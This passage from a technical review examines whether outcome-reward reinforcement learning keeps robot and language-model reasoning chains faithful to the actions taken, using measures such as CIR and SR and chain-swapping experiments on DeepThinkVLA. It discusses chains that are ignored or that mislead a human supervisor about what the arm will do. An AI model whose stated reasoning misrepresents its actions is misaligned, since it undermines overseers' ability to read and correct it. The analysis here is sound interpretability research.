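The reward also trains the arm. Going left succeeds whichever word the policy wrote, so training raises p_R as well as p_L. An attempt that failed because the text was wrong can therefore be fixed in two ways: the policy can learn to write the correct word, or the arm can learn to disregard the wrong one. The success reward does not distinguish between them. If the text improves first, the policy rarely writes "right", so the arm gets little training on moving after that word and p_R stays low. If the arm improves first, p_R catches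 up with p_L and the reward gives the policy less reason to write the correct word. An arm that computes its movements directly from the image and instruction starts closer to the second outcome.

Training can therefore end in very different states with the same success rate.

| End state | q | p_L | p_R | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used and true | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 97% |
| ignored and plausible | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 97% |
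| used but misleading | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 97% |

In the second state, a fifth of the chains name the wrong drawer, and the reward does nothing to change that. The third state is the worst for a human supervisor, who would read "right" and expect the arm to go right. A complete reversal is unlikely after supervised fine-tuning on correctly labelled demonstrations, and the drift penalty would discourage it. It is easier to imagine a milder version in which a wrong description of a location happens to trigger the correct reach.

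Trinh and colleagues measured DeepThinkVLA's success rates with intact and swapped object names, which gives a rough estimate of the gap for a real policy. If these rates stand in for p_L and p_R, the gap is about 0.21, well below the 0.8 for an arm that follows the text but above the 0.05 for one that mostly ignores it.

### Forty text tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the issue in language models, where experiments are much cheaper than with robots. They defined two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on its having written the whole chain. For a question x, a chain z of T tokens and an answer y, the researchers cut the chain off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of its original answer:

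pₖ = π(y | x, z₁…zₖ)

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, and Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of yes. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full chain and 0.1 after a truncated one, the divergence is 0.53 (with logarithms to base 2). If the probability is already 0.85 after the truncated chain, the divergence is 0.004. A CIR near zero means the model's answer was already set before it began to reason.

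Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) shows whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer itself from the chain, which leaves z′, and give this to a second model, the verifier. The verifier answers once with the question, ŷ(x, z′), and once without it, ŷ(z′):

SR = 1 if ŷ(x, z′) = ŷ(z′), and 0 otherwise

Yu and colleagues note that a chain can score well on SR without containing every necessary step, so low scores are more informative than high ones.

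They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 40 automatically scored puzzle and calculation tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. On the other tasks the measures held steady or rose, so training on answers does not always weaken the reasoning. But both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Final values also correlated with initial ones (0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). This fits the drawer example, which suggests that how training affects the text depends on how much the model uses it at the start.

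To test whether the chains had contributed to the improvement in accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about as well as the one that reasoned, and on average was 5 points more accurate. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned was 18 points ahead. So on the first group of tasks, the model had learned without any help from its chains.

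Some of these chains are empty. On a matrix puzzle, the model came to write only a general plan of the operations, without any intermediate matrix. On a number-placement puzzle, a Llama model with three billion parameters ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the example layout in its instructions.

The decline was larger in a 1.5B-parameter model. In a 7B model, SR generally improved, though CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, its CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

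Even there, the reasoning could be false. One question asks for the area of a region that is actually a square. In one printed chain from the end of training, the model describes a triangle with the wrong corners, calculates its area as 4.5, and gives that as its answer. The square's area is also 4.5, so the outcome reward would reinforce the false geometry. Neither CIR nor SR would expose the error, because neither compares the chain with the facts.

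### Two remedies

The first remedy is a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions. They trained the 3B model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and then applied the usual outcome reward.

| Example solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
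| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached about 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. The examples gave the model useful text before training on the reward began, so better text led to more success.

This would probably work less well for a robot. DeepThinkVLA learned from far more annotated examples, yet masking its chains barely reduced its performance. One likely reason is that the example solutions for the text tasks contained the intermediate results that lead to the answer, whereas a robot's annotation contains only a subgoal. DeepThinkVLA was also fine-tuned on the movements themselves, which the policy could learn from the image.

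The second remedy needs no example solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

R = R_outcome + α · SR or R = R_outcome + β · CIR

Yu and colleagues estimated CIR at ten points along the chain instead of at every token to save computation. Setting both weights, α and β, to 1.0 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also matched the baseline's accuracy, although they learned more slowly at first. On tasks the model almost never solved at the start, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it gives no information about how to solve them.

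A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing paraphrases of the question. SR still improved. But neither the joint reward nor the outcome reward tests whether the reasoning is true. In one chain, a model trained with SR had to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of digits alternate. It considered two patterns, found that each needed ten swaps, and concluded that the minimum was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". A reader can recover the answer from this chain even though the reasoning makes no sense.

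### When the task requires the steps

There is a good argument on the other side. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that GRPO favours correct reasoning under certain conditions. Let α now be the probability of a correct answer after a correct chain, β the probability after an incorrect one, p the share of chains that are correct, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages are

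correct chain: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect chain: −p(α − β)/σ

The difference α − β plays the same role as p_L − p_R in the drawer example. When it is positive, training makes correct chains more common. Wen and colleagues assume it is positive because pretraining gives language models sound logical habits, but they acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a biased chain leads to the right answer by coincidence.

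Their training run on mathematics problems, with a 32-billion-parameter model, supports the theorem but shows how slow the effect can be. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another model, rose from the first steps of training. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. By then, almost all attempts at those questions earned the same reward, so the reward gave training little basis for favoring correct reasoning over flawed reasoning.

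The pressure should be strongest when a task cannot be solved without intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies such a task. The model receives a starting point and a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate trails of points, and must name the last point on the trail from that starting point. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer (the standard type of language model) with a fixed number of layers cannot always do this in one step. It can do so by writing down the points along the way.

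A simplified one-layer transformer that begins with a slight preference for moving forward provably learns to follow the trail point by point when only its final answer is rewarded, provided the training data include enough easy cases, where the start is near the end of the trail. Without these cases, the model would remain almost unchanged even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the trail. An experiment with a three-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles was consistent with this. The model solved 52.9% of the hardest puzzles when trained only on those, and 96.2% when trained on a mixture of all difficulties. In a version with a single sequence of dependent calculations, 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the natural step-by-step method.

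The drawer example shows why it matters whether the arm needs the chain to succeed. Suppose the correct drawer varies between attempts, and neither the image nor the instruction identifies it, so the arm can learn it only from the chain. If the arm learned to go left after reading "right", it would fail whenever the right-hand drawer was the target. Rewarding success would therefore preserve the gap between p_L and p_R, and the arm would keep using the text.

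Even when a model must write out reasoning to succeed, a success reward does not determine what form that reasoning takes. Ran-Milo and colleagues also constructed a model that moves back and forth along the correct path for an arbitrarily long time before reaching the end, and it earns almost the full reward. Training in their setting favours the direct route, but the reward does not require it. Useful reasoning also does not have to be readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that several large models trained on outcomes often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer, though this finding does not establish whether the illegible parts helped to produce the answer.

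### From text answers to movement

The gradient argument also applies to embodied agents, because it relies only on the split between chain and action. The measurements of Yu and colleagues transfer less well. Their models had at most seven billion parameters and gave one short answer per question. A rollout on LIBERO can contain thirty chains and 2,100 motor values, with a single reward at the end. If the policy names the wrong object in one chain, it can name the right one ten simulation steps later and still finish the task. An error in one chain therefore affects success less than a wrong line in a calculation would, so the reward puts less pressure on each chain's content.

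Robots also seldom face tasks that require written steps. On LIBERO, the instruction and the image together specify what to do. The large benefit of chains on NumberLine suggests that written steps matter more in text games. A household agent might also need its text as a memory if it had to search many drawers and could tell which ones it had already opened only by reading its earlier chains.

Models that answer questions about images are closer to robots, because they too can bypass the chain of thought and use the picture directly. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on counting and spatial questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right layout and 0.1 for the layout alone. As training progressed, accuracy rose, but the final answer agreed less often with the conclusion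 of the chain. We would expect this if the answer came increasingly from the image. However, as Zhao and colleagues note, the result is evidence only about consistency, and it does not show how the model reached its answers.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Of Chains and Gains*. They trained models to write a chain about an image's visual quality and then rate that quality. They measured how closely the model's ratings agreed with people's, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. They then replaced each chain with one about a different image. Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the correlation of a seven-billion-parameter model from 0.60 to 0.05, and the model's ratings followed the other image instead. After training, the same swap lowered the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.81.

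Yet the chains had become more useful. When the untrained model rated images using the trained model's chains, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Training had improved the chains while making the ratings depend on them less, as when q and p_R rise together in the drawer example.

Replacing the chains with filler words hardly affected the ratings, even before training. The untrained model therefore did not need a chain, but a false one easily misled it, so a measure based on truncation, such as CIR, could miss this kind of influence. Reliance on the chains also depended on model size. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward still relied heavily on its text, since swapping the chains lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.39.

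## Testing whether actions depend on the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a policy's actions depend on its reasoning chain is to change the chain and see what the robot does. DeepThinkVLA suits this test because it finishes writing the chain before it computes any of the 70 action values. Software can pause the policy at that point, edit the chain, and let the policy continue with the same image and instruction, so any change in the robot's movement is caused by the edit.

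### What a faithful policy would have to do

Foutter and colleagues define a standard for such tests, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. Their driving planner writes a scene description (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a named manoeuvre (z₃), and then outputs a path (a). In a faithful planner, each of these would depend only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

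The observation o appears only in the first factor, so the camera image can affect the path only through the text. But in DeepThinkVLA, the image and the instruction can affect the action directly.

Testing for this property means overwriting a step. Let do(zₖ = zₖ′) stand for replacing step k with different text, zₖ′. The planner is mechanistically faithful if, for every step and every replacement,

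p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, z₁…zₖ₋₁) = E[ p(a | z₃) ]

where the average runs over the later steps that the planner generates from zₖ′. The right-hand side does not contain o. Suppose the planner wrote "lane keeping" and someone changes this to "turn right". The path must then turn right, even though the image originally led the planner to keep its lane. If the path still tended toward the old lane, there would have to be another channel from the image to the action.

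Taken literally, this standard would exclude almost every useful robot policy, because a robot needs the image to move accurately. A more practical version applies only to what the text specifies. The chain must determine the object or the manoeuvre, but the image can supply the geometry. The robot experiments below are relevant to this version.

Checking whether the text and the movement agree is easier than intervening, but agreement doesn't show that the movement depends on the text. Foutter and colleagues list five pairs to compare: the image with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre with the path, and the justification with the path. They prove that a mechanistically faithful planner would pass all five checks if the judge were perfect. However, an unfaithful planner can also pass them. It might brake because the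 image shows a red light and, separately, write "yield" for the same reason. The text and the path would agree on every drive, even though the planner would still brake if "yield" were deleted.

The proof also assumes that each step follows from the one before it in the ordinary meaning of the words. In the drawer example, one possible end state was an arm that goes left after "right" and right after "left". If its movements depended only on the text, that arm would satisfy the equation above, even though its text and movements would never agree. A tester therefore needs both an intervention, to show that the text affects the action, and a check that the two agree, to show that the effect is the one a reader would expect.

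### Four ways to change the chain

The procedure starts with ordinary rollouts from a fixed set of starting positions. In a control, the software then removes each chain and puts the same text back. If success changes, the software itself is disturbing the policy. Trinh and colleagues ran this control on DeepThinkVLA at a single state, but not over whole rollouts. The numbers in the action changed by at most 0.024.

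The tester then repeats the rollouts with altered chains. The software has to alter the chain at every query, because DeepThinkVLA writes a new one every ten simulation steps, which would replace a chain edited only once.

One option is the masking test described earlier, which blanks the chain. If success falls, this may be partly because the policy has never had to act without text. If success holds, the image and the instruction are enough for the task, but the chain may still affect actions when it is present. The truncation measure of Yu and colleagues has the same limitation.

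Another test is to scramble the chain of reasoning by shuffling its sentences or replacing its words with random tokens. If the success rate holds, the altered features of the text do not matter for these tasks. A drop shows that the text affects the agent's actions, but it is harder to interpret because nonsense might disrupt a policy in ways that no real chain would.

A more precise change is to replace one object's name with another's and leave the rest of the text alone. If success falls, and especially if the arm goes to the newly named object, the name influences the choice of target. If success holds, either the instruction and image outweighed the chain, or the scene did not contain the newly named object. The swap tests only whether the finished chain affects the action, not whether one sentence of the chain led to the next, which the definition of Foutter and colleagues requires.

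The last test gives the policy a wrong instruction together with correct reasoning for the original task. If the arm performs the original task, the reasoning can override the instruction. If it does not, either the instruction overrides the reasoning or the conflict stops the policy from doing either task. This test cannot show how much the policy uses the reasoning in normal operation, when the reasoning and the instruction usually agree.

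None of the four tests shows whether the policy's own reasoning is true. A policy that acted on whatever its reasoning said would respond strongly to every edit, even if most of what it wrote were false.

### Blank chains and nonsense chains

Yin and colleagues compared DeepThinkVLA's full reasoning chains with blank chains and with random tokens. Their standard evaluation uses 50 starting positions per task, for a total of 500 rollouts per suite.

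| Suite | Full chain | Blank chain | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 96.8% | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 94.2% | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Average | 96.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% |

The full-chain figures come from the supervised model, before reinforcement learning, but the blank-chain figures match those that Yin and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for the model after reinforcement learning. For the supervised model with a blank chain, they report an average of 96.4%, which differs by a tenth of a point. That difference doesn't affect the interpretation, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about which model produced the random-token results.

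Blanking the reasoning chain lowered the average success rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about six rollouts in 2,000, which could easily be chance. Replacing the chain with random tokens lowered it by almost 12 points. Nearly four-fifths of that loss came from LIBERO-Goal, where success fell by more than a third.

To explain this pattern, Yin and colleagues propose that the policy uses a coherent chain when there is one and otherwise falls back on a learned link from what it sees to how it moves. On LIBERO-Goal, the opening image fits all ten tasks, yet the policy reached 96.0% success with a blank chain, so this fallback must also use the instruction.

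A reasoning chain can be unnecessary and still do harm. Without the chain, the instruction is enough for the agent to act correctly. But when the chain is present and its content is wrong, it influences the agent's movement along with the instruction, and the agent can make the wrong movement.

The way attention works suggests a possible mechanism. Each action slot draws on all the positions it can access, with weights that add up to one. Nearly all of this weight can go to the image and the instruction when the chain is an empty placeholder, but if it contains dozens of random tokens, some of the weight goes to them and their content affects the calculated movement. This is a conjecture, since Yin and colleagues did not examine the network's internals.

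Blanking the chain only removes information, whereas random tokens add misleading information, so the random-token test is not a stronger version of the blanking test. Yin and colleagues reasonably conclude from the random-token result that a chain's coherence is critical once the policy has text to use. But the result does not show that the policy needed a coherent chain, since it succeeded almost every time with an empty placeholder.

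Results also depend on how the tester produces the nonsense. In an earlier set of experiments on LIBERO-Goal, Trinh and colleagues replaced a growing share of each chain with random tokens:

| Share of tokens replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 96.7% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 86.0% | 80.2% |

Even with every token replaced, success was 20 points higher than in the corresponding test by Yin and colleagues. The two groups may have drawn their random tokens differently or tested different checkpoints (saved versions of the model). A score for "random reasoning" means little unless the testers explain how they generated the tokens.

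In a more selective and informative test, Trinh and colleagues reversed direction words in the chains, turning "left" into "right" and "top" into "bottom". Success changed by no more than about 2.5 points in any suite. Shuffling the sentences also made almost no difference. The policy seems to take positions from the image rather than the chain. If a chain put the stove on the wrong side of the table, the arm would probably still reach it, so a success reward would do little to correct the text.

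### Setting the chain against the instruction

Object names matter more than directions. The program that swapped "stove" for "cream cheese box" in the earlier example replaces each object name in a text with another from a list of 29. Trinh and colleagues could apply it to the instruction, the chain or both.

The experiment had four conditions, each with 600 rollouts on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. The first left the instruction and the chain unaltered. The second altered only the chain. The third altered the instruction and let the policy write its own chain from it, so that both were wrong. The fourth combined the wrong instruction with a correct chain. To keep this chain matched to the current scene, the software gave the policy the correct instruction and the current image at every query and saved the chain it generated. It then gave the policy the wrong instruction along with the saved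 chain.

| | Correct chain | Wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Wrong instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning chain raised success on the original task by 47.8 points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), and all ten tasks improved. If the chain made no difference and each task were equally likely to improve or worsen, all ten would improve in about one in a thousand experiments (1/2¹⁰). The recovery could not have come from the image, because it was compatible with every task in the suite.

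The results also show that the chain is only one source of the goal. If it were the sole source, success would have been about 11.5% with a wrong chain and a correct instruction, and about 97.3% with a correct chain and a wrong instruction. The actual figures were 76.5% and 59.3%. DeepThinkVLA therefore lacks mechanistic faithfulness, even in the weaker form that concerns only the choice of target.

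A correct instruction partly compensates for a wrong chain, and vice versa. Performance fell by 20.8 points when only the chain was wrong and by 38.0 points when only the instruction was wrong. When both were wrong, it fell by 85.8 points, more than the 58.8 expected if the two losses simply added up. The chain matters most when the instruction does not supply the right goal, so a test with a correct instruction can understate the chain's influence.

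Before running the condition with a correct chain and a wrong instruction, Trinh and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the chain, rather than the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on. They predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 points of normal. It was 38.0 points below normal, which falsified the prediction by their own criteria. The chain has a large effect on the choice of target, but it is not the only major influence.

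A wrong instruction hurt performance more than a wrong chain did, but this doesn't establish that the instruction matters more. Trinh and colleagues had planned to compare the two conditions. They calculated that ten tasks would give only a 39% chance of detecting the expected difference, so they decided before the run not to test it for significance. The comparison is also uneven because the wrong instruction stays the same throughout a rollout, whereas the replacements in the chain can change from one query to the next if the policy mentions different objects or mentions them in a different order. A false chain may therefore influence the arm less consistently than a false instruction.

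The effect of the correct chain varied widely across tasks. With a wrong instruction, it raised success from 3.3% to 90.0% on turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% on putting the wine bottle on the rack. Some of this variation may come from the wording of the wrong instructions, since the program chose one per task in each of three runs, giving each task at most three. The list of names also includes both "bowl" and "black bowl", so a replacement may occasionally have left the instruction's meaning unchanged.

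Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA but identified the model only as the "released checkpoint". This was probably the version trained with reinforcement learning, because an earlier account of their experiments describes the model as fine-tuned with reasoning and reinforcement learning, and Yin and colleagues call the version trained with reinforcement learning their official checkpoint. Trinh and colleagues did not run the same conditions on the supervised model, so their results do not show whether reinforcement learning made the actions more or less dependent on the reasoning.

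The results also don't establish how other policies behave. Trinh and colleagues cite *TRAP*, an experiment that also paired chains with mismatched instructions. GraspVLA, one of the policies tested, carried out the task in the chain in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

### Smaller effects and open explanations

Before the four-condition experiment, Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in the reasoning chain on all four suites. Success fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. The effect was largest where only language could identify the goal. On LIBERO-Long, eight of the nine scenes have just one task, so the image usually determines what to do.

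There are no results for correct chains with wrong instructions on the other three suites. The researchers had rebuilt their software since the earlier experiments, and when they repeated 200 ordinary rollouts as a check, three had different outcomes. They had decided in advance not to compare conditions across software versions if outcomes differed, and they reran the other conditions only on LIBERO-Goal.

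Trinh and colleagues leave open several explanations for their main results, including the 38-point shortfall. The shortfall may have occurred because the wrong instruction pulled the arm toward the wrong goal, or because the policy performs worse when its two texts conflict. They suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms, which would change the text without creating a conflict.

The software may also have contributed to the losses. Only the conditions with an altered or inserted chain pass text back into the policy. Running the put-it-back control over whole rollouts would measure any effect of this step.

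The success rate also does not show what the arm did when it failed. It may have pursued the wrongly named object or dropped the right one. A tester could tell these cases apart by checking whether the arm completed the altered task, if that task was possible.

The new name often referred to an object missing from the LIBERO-Goal scene, as most names on the list do. Trinh and colleagues examined five rollouts of "turn on the stove" with an altered chain. In three, the new name referred to a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the arm turned on the stove as instructed. In the other two, the new name referred to the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm acted on it instead. One of these is the rollout described earlier. In the other, the chain called for turning a knob on the cream cheese, and the arm never touched the stove's knob.

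Five rollouts of one task are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern is general, the 76.5% success rate combines harmless errors, where the named object was absent and the arm had nothing to reach for, with more serious ones. Naming a wrong object that is present could then reduce success much more than the average suggests. A follow-up experiment could swap in only objects that are present and count how often the arm goes to them.

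### False reasoning in models that answer questions

Vision-language models show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues tested five models that different groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same seven-billion-parameter base. The models answered questions about images, many about where objects were. To suppress reasoning, the researchers filled in each model's reasoning chain with a short statement that the final answer came next.

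This made 25 comparisons across five sets of questions. Accuracy rose in twelve, fell in twelve and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 points, and the largest gains, of five to six points, came on questions that required several steps. As with DeepThinkVLA, removing the reasoning usually made little difference to the score. But Zhao and colleagues also report the models' certainty for four of the sets, and it fell on all four, even when accuracy improved. A test that counts only correct answers, or only successful rollouts, would not detect this drop in certainty.

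Zhao and colleagues then started the chain with a false statement, such as that an object's right side faced the camera when it did not, and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, and adding "But I think" after the statement restored part of it. These models could correct the error as they continued writing, whereas DeepThinkVLA could not in the swap test because the software altered its chain only after the chain was complete.

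Some models still answered correctly. Zhao and colleagues had another model compare each answer with the conclusion of the reasoning before it, and many of the correct answers contradicted that reasoning. The models least affected by the false statement were also the ones whose answers matched their reasoning least often, even in ordinary use.

The same tension affects robots. When DeepThinkVLA turned on the stove despite a reasoning chain about milk, the rollout counted as a success, but a supervisor reading the chain would have been misled about what the arm was about to do. A policy that resists false text is safer when its reasoning goes wrong, but its text is a poorer guide to its movements, and rewriting the text is a less reliable way to correct them.

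According to Zhao and colleagues, closed models resisted misleading text much better than open models, and their reasoning was more consistent with their answers. But the researchers could not insert text into the closed models' reasoning, so they prompted the models to begin with the false statement. The models may treat this instruction differently from text in their own reasoning, which makes the comparison with open models less exact.

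### Reading the results together

Each test leaves open some explanations that another test can rule out. The table applies when the task requires language and putting the original reasoning back does not affect success.

| Blank chain | Wrong object in chain | Correct chain, wrong instruction | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no drop | no drop | no recovery | The chain has little influence on the choice of target. |
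| no drop | drop | partial recovery | The chain influences the target but is not needed, as with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal. |
| no drop | no drop | recovery | The chain can guide the arm, but a correct instruction overrides it. |
| drop | drop | near-full recovery | The policy takes its target mainly from the chain. |
| drop | no drop | no recovery | The policy needs some text, but not the object's name. Other parts of the chain may matter, or any filler might do. |

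A drop with random tokens is consistent with every row, so it cannot show which one applies. Each row also describes a policy only under the test's conditions. For example, DeepThinkVLA's reasoning chains made more difference when Yin and colleagues changed how the robot's joints could move, as the next section describes.

We learn little from these tests when the scene alone determines the task. If a kitchen contains one pot and one stove, and every demonstration in that kitchen put the pot on the stove, the policy can succeed whatever its chain contains. Blanking the chain would then have no effect, even if the policy relied on the chain in other scenes. An apparent recovery would also be uninformative, because the policy might have inferred the goal from the image. A drop after an object swap would still show that the text had some influence, but the size of the drop would not show how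 much the policy uses the text when it needs to. To check whether a task is suitable, a tester can blank both the instruction and the chain. If the policy still succeeds, the task does not require language, and the tester should choose one in which the same scene allows several goals.

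## What task-success training has changed in practice

To find out what the success reward changed, researchers must take the same measurements before and after reinforcement learning, not just test the finished policy. Yin and colleagues made this comparison for robot arms, and Foutter and colleagues made it for driving planners.

### Success rates before and after

Yin and colleagues measured DeepThinkVLA's success in simulation after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

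| Benchmark | Supervised | After reinforcement learning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.2% | 96.6% | −0.6 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 96.8% | 96.4% | −0.4 |
| LIBERO-Long | 94.2% | 96.2% | +2.0 |
| LIBERO average | 96.8% | 97.0% | +0.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 79.0% | 79.1% | +0.1 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 52.5% | 59.3% | +6.8 |

The LIBERO average hardly changed. In 2,000 rollouts, the second version succeeded five more times than the first, with ten more successes on LIBERO-Long, three fewer on LIBERO-Spatial and two fewer on LIBERO-Goal. Even the gain on LIBERO-Long could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points.

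LIBERO left little room for improvement, because at a success rate of 96.8% most groups of eight rollouts succeed entirely and give the policy nothing to learn from. On the harder RoboTwin 2.0, the supervised version succeeded 52.5% of the time. At that rate, if every task were equally hard, fewer than one group in a hundred would have eight identical results, so nearly every group would give the policy something to learn from. Success rose on all twelve tasks, by 1 to 19 points. If training made no difference and each task were equally likely to improve or worsen, all twelve would improve about once in 4,000 experiments.

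It is less clear whether better reasoning produced this gain. Yin and colleagues report no RoboTwin results for a version without chains, and the policy in *SimpleVLA-RL*, which writes no reasoning, also improved greatly when trained with a success reward. The gain was smallest (3.5 points) on the four longest tasks, compared with 7.5 points on the four shortest and 9.5 on the four in between. If written reasoning mainly helps a policy keep track of a long task, as Yin and colleagues suggest, better reasoning should have helped most on the longest tasks. But a longer rollout spreads a single reward over more chains and movements, which makes any improvement harder to learn.

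On LIBERO-Plus, reinforcement learning changed DeepThinkVLA's success rate by no more than 0.9 points in any of the seven categories. The 79.0% in the paper's abstract is the supervised version's score, so reinforcement learning did not contribute to the policy's 17.4-point lead over π0-FAST on this benchmark.

### A version trained without chains

Yin and colleagues also trained DeepThinkVLA without reasoning chains at any stage, using the same decoder and reinforcement learning procedure. This control shows how the reward affects a policy that can improve only its movements.

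| Average success on LIBERO | Supervised | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without chains | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| Trained with chains | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Advantage of chains (points) | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The researchers cite the 3.2-point advantage in the last column as evidence that the decoder and the training recipe do not account for the whole result. That is fair, but the supervised policy with chains already had a 4.1-point advantage. Chains therefore helped on LIBERO before the success reward was added, and the reward did not increase their benefit.

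The advantage of the policy with chains narrowed most on LIBERO-Goal, from 7.2 to 4.6 points. That policy was failing only 3.2% of its rollouts when reinforcement learning began, so it had less room to improve than the policy without chains. The smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the chains became less useful.

### Changing the arm's joint limits

Yin and colleagues' main evidence that task-success training affects the reasoning comes from a robustness test. They changed the simulated arm's joint limits so that it had to reach the same goals by different movements. They reasoned that new joint limits test how well a policy can turn a subgoal into a movement it was not trained on, whereas a new camera angle leaves the right movement largely the same.

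| Policy | Chain at run time | Normal joints | New limits | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | none | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised | written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised | blank | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | blank | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

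The supervised policy lost as much as π0-FAST, which does not reason, so the researchers conclude that the supervised policy's chains played no part in adapting to the new limits. Reinforcement learning reduced the drop to 24.4 points. Blanking the chains then widened it to 27.7, from which they infer that reinforcement learning made the chains matter for action. They call supervised chains "fake reasoning" and say the reward turns them into a working plan.

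The third row of the table weakens this argument. Blanking the chains widened the supervised policy's drop by 3.9 points, slightly more than the 3.3 points after reinforcement learning. By the researchers' own measure, the chains mattered about as much before the success reward as after it.

Most of the added robustness seems to come from parts of the policy other than the written chains. Reinforcement learning reduced the drop by 7.6 points when both versions wrote chains as usual, and by 8.2 points when both had blank chains. Even in a deliberately uneven comparison, the drop was 4.3 points smaller for the later policy without its chains than for the supervised policy with them, which is over half of the 7.6. The simplest explanation is that practice in simulation improved the policy's movements.

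The comparison with π0-FAST is also weaker than it looks. The two policies' success rates dropped by similar amounts from different starting points, and the supervised DeepThinkVLA still succeeded 10.9 points more often under the new limits. The policies also have different decoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. A better comparison would test the version trained without chains under the new limits, before and after reinforcement learning. If it also gained about eight points, the robustness would not depend on chains.

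Reinforcement learning may have changed the role of the chains without these figures showing it. Yin and colleagues report no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. If each average rests on 2,000 rollouts, as in the standard evaluation, the standard error of the change in the chains' effect is about two points, so a modest change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Under the new limits, the chains' benefit grew slightly on three suites but fell from 8.2 to 2.8 points on LIBERO-Long. With 500 rollouts per suite, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance alone could produce.

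One part of the researchers' interpretation has better support. In both versions, blanking the chains lowered performance by about four points under the new limits, but only about half a point with normal joints. The chains therefore seem to help more when the usual movements no longer work. Alternatively, an empty placeholder, which the policy did not see in training, may do more harm when the task is already difficult.

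### The quality of the chains after training

A success reward could also have degraded the text, for example by reducing every chain to the same stock phrase. Yin and colleagues looked for this in 1,000 chains from the version trained with reinforcement learning, half written under normal conditions and half under the new joint limits. Nearly all passed the keyword checks described earlier. Six mentioned an unexpected object, and one had a malformed layout.

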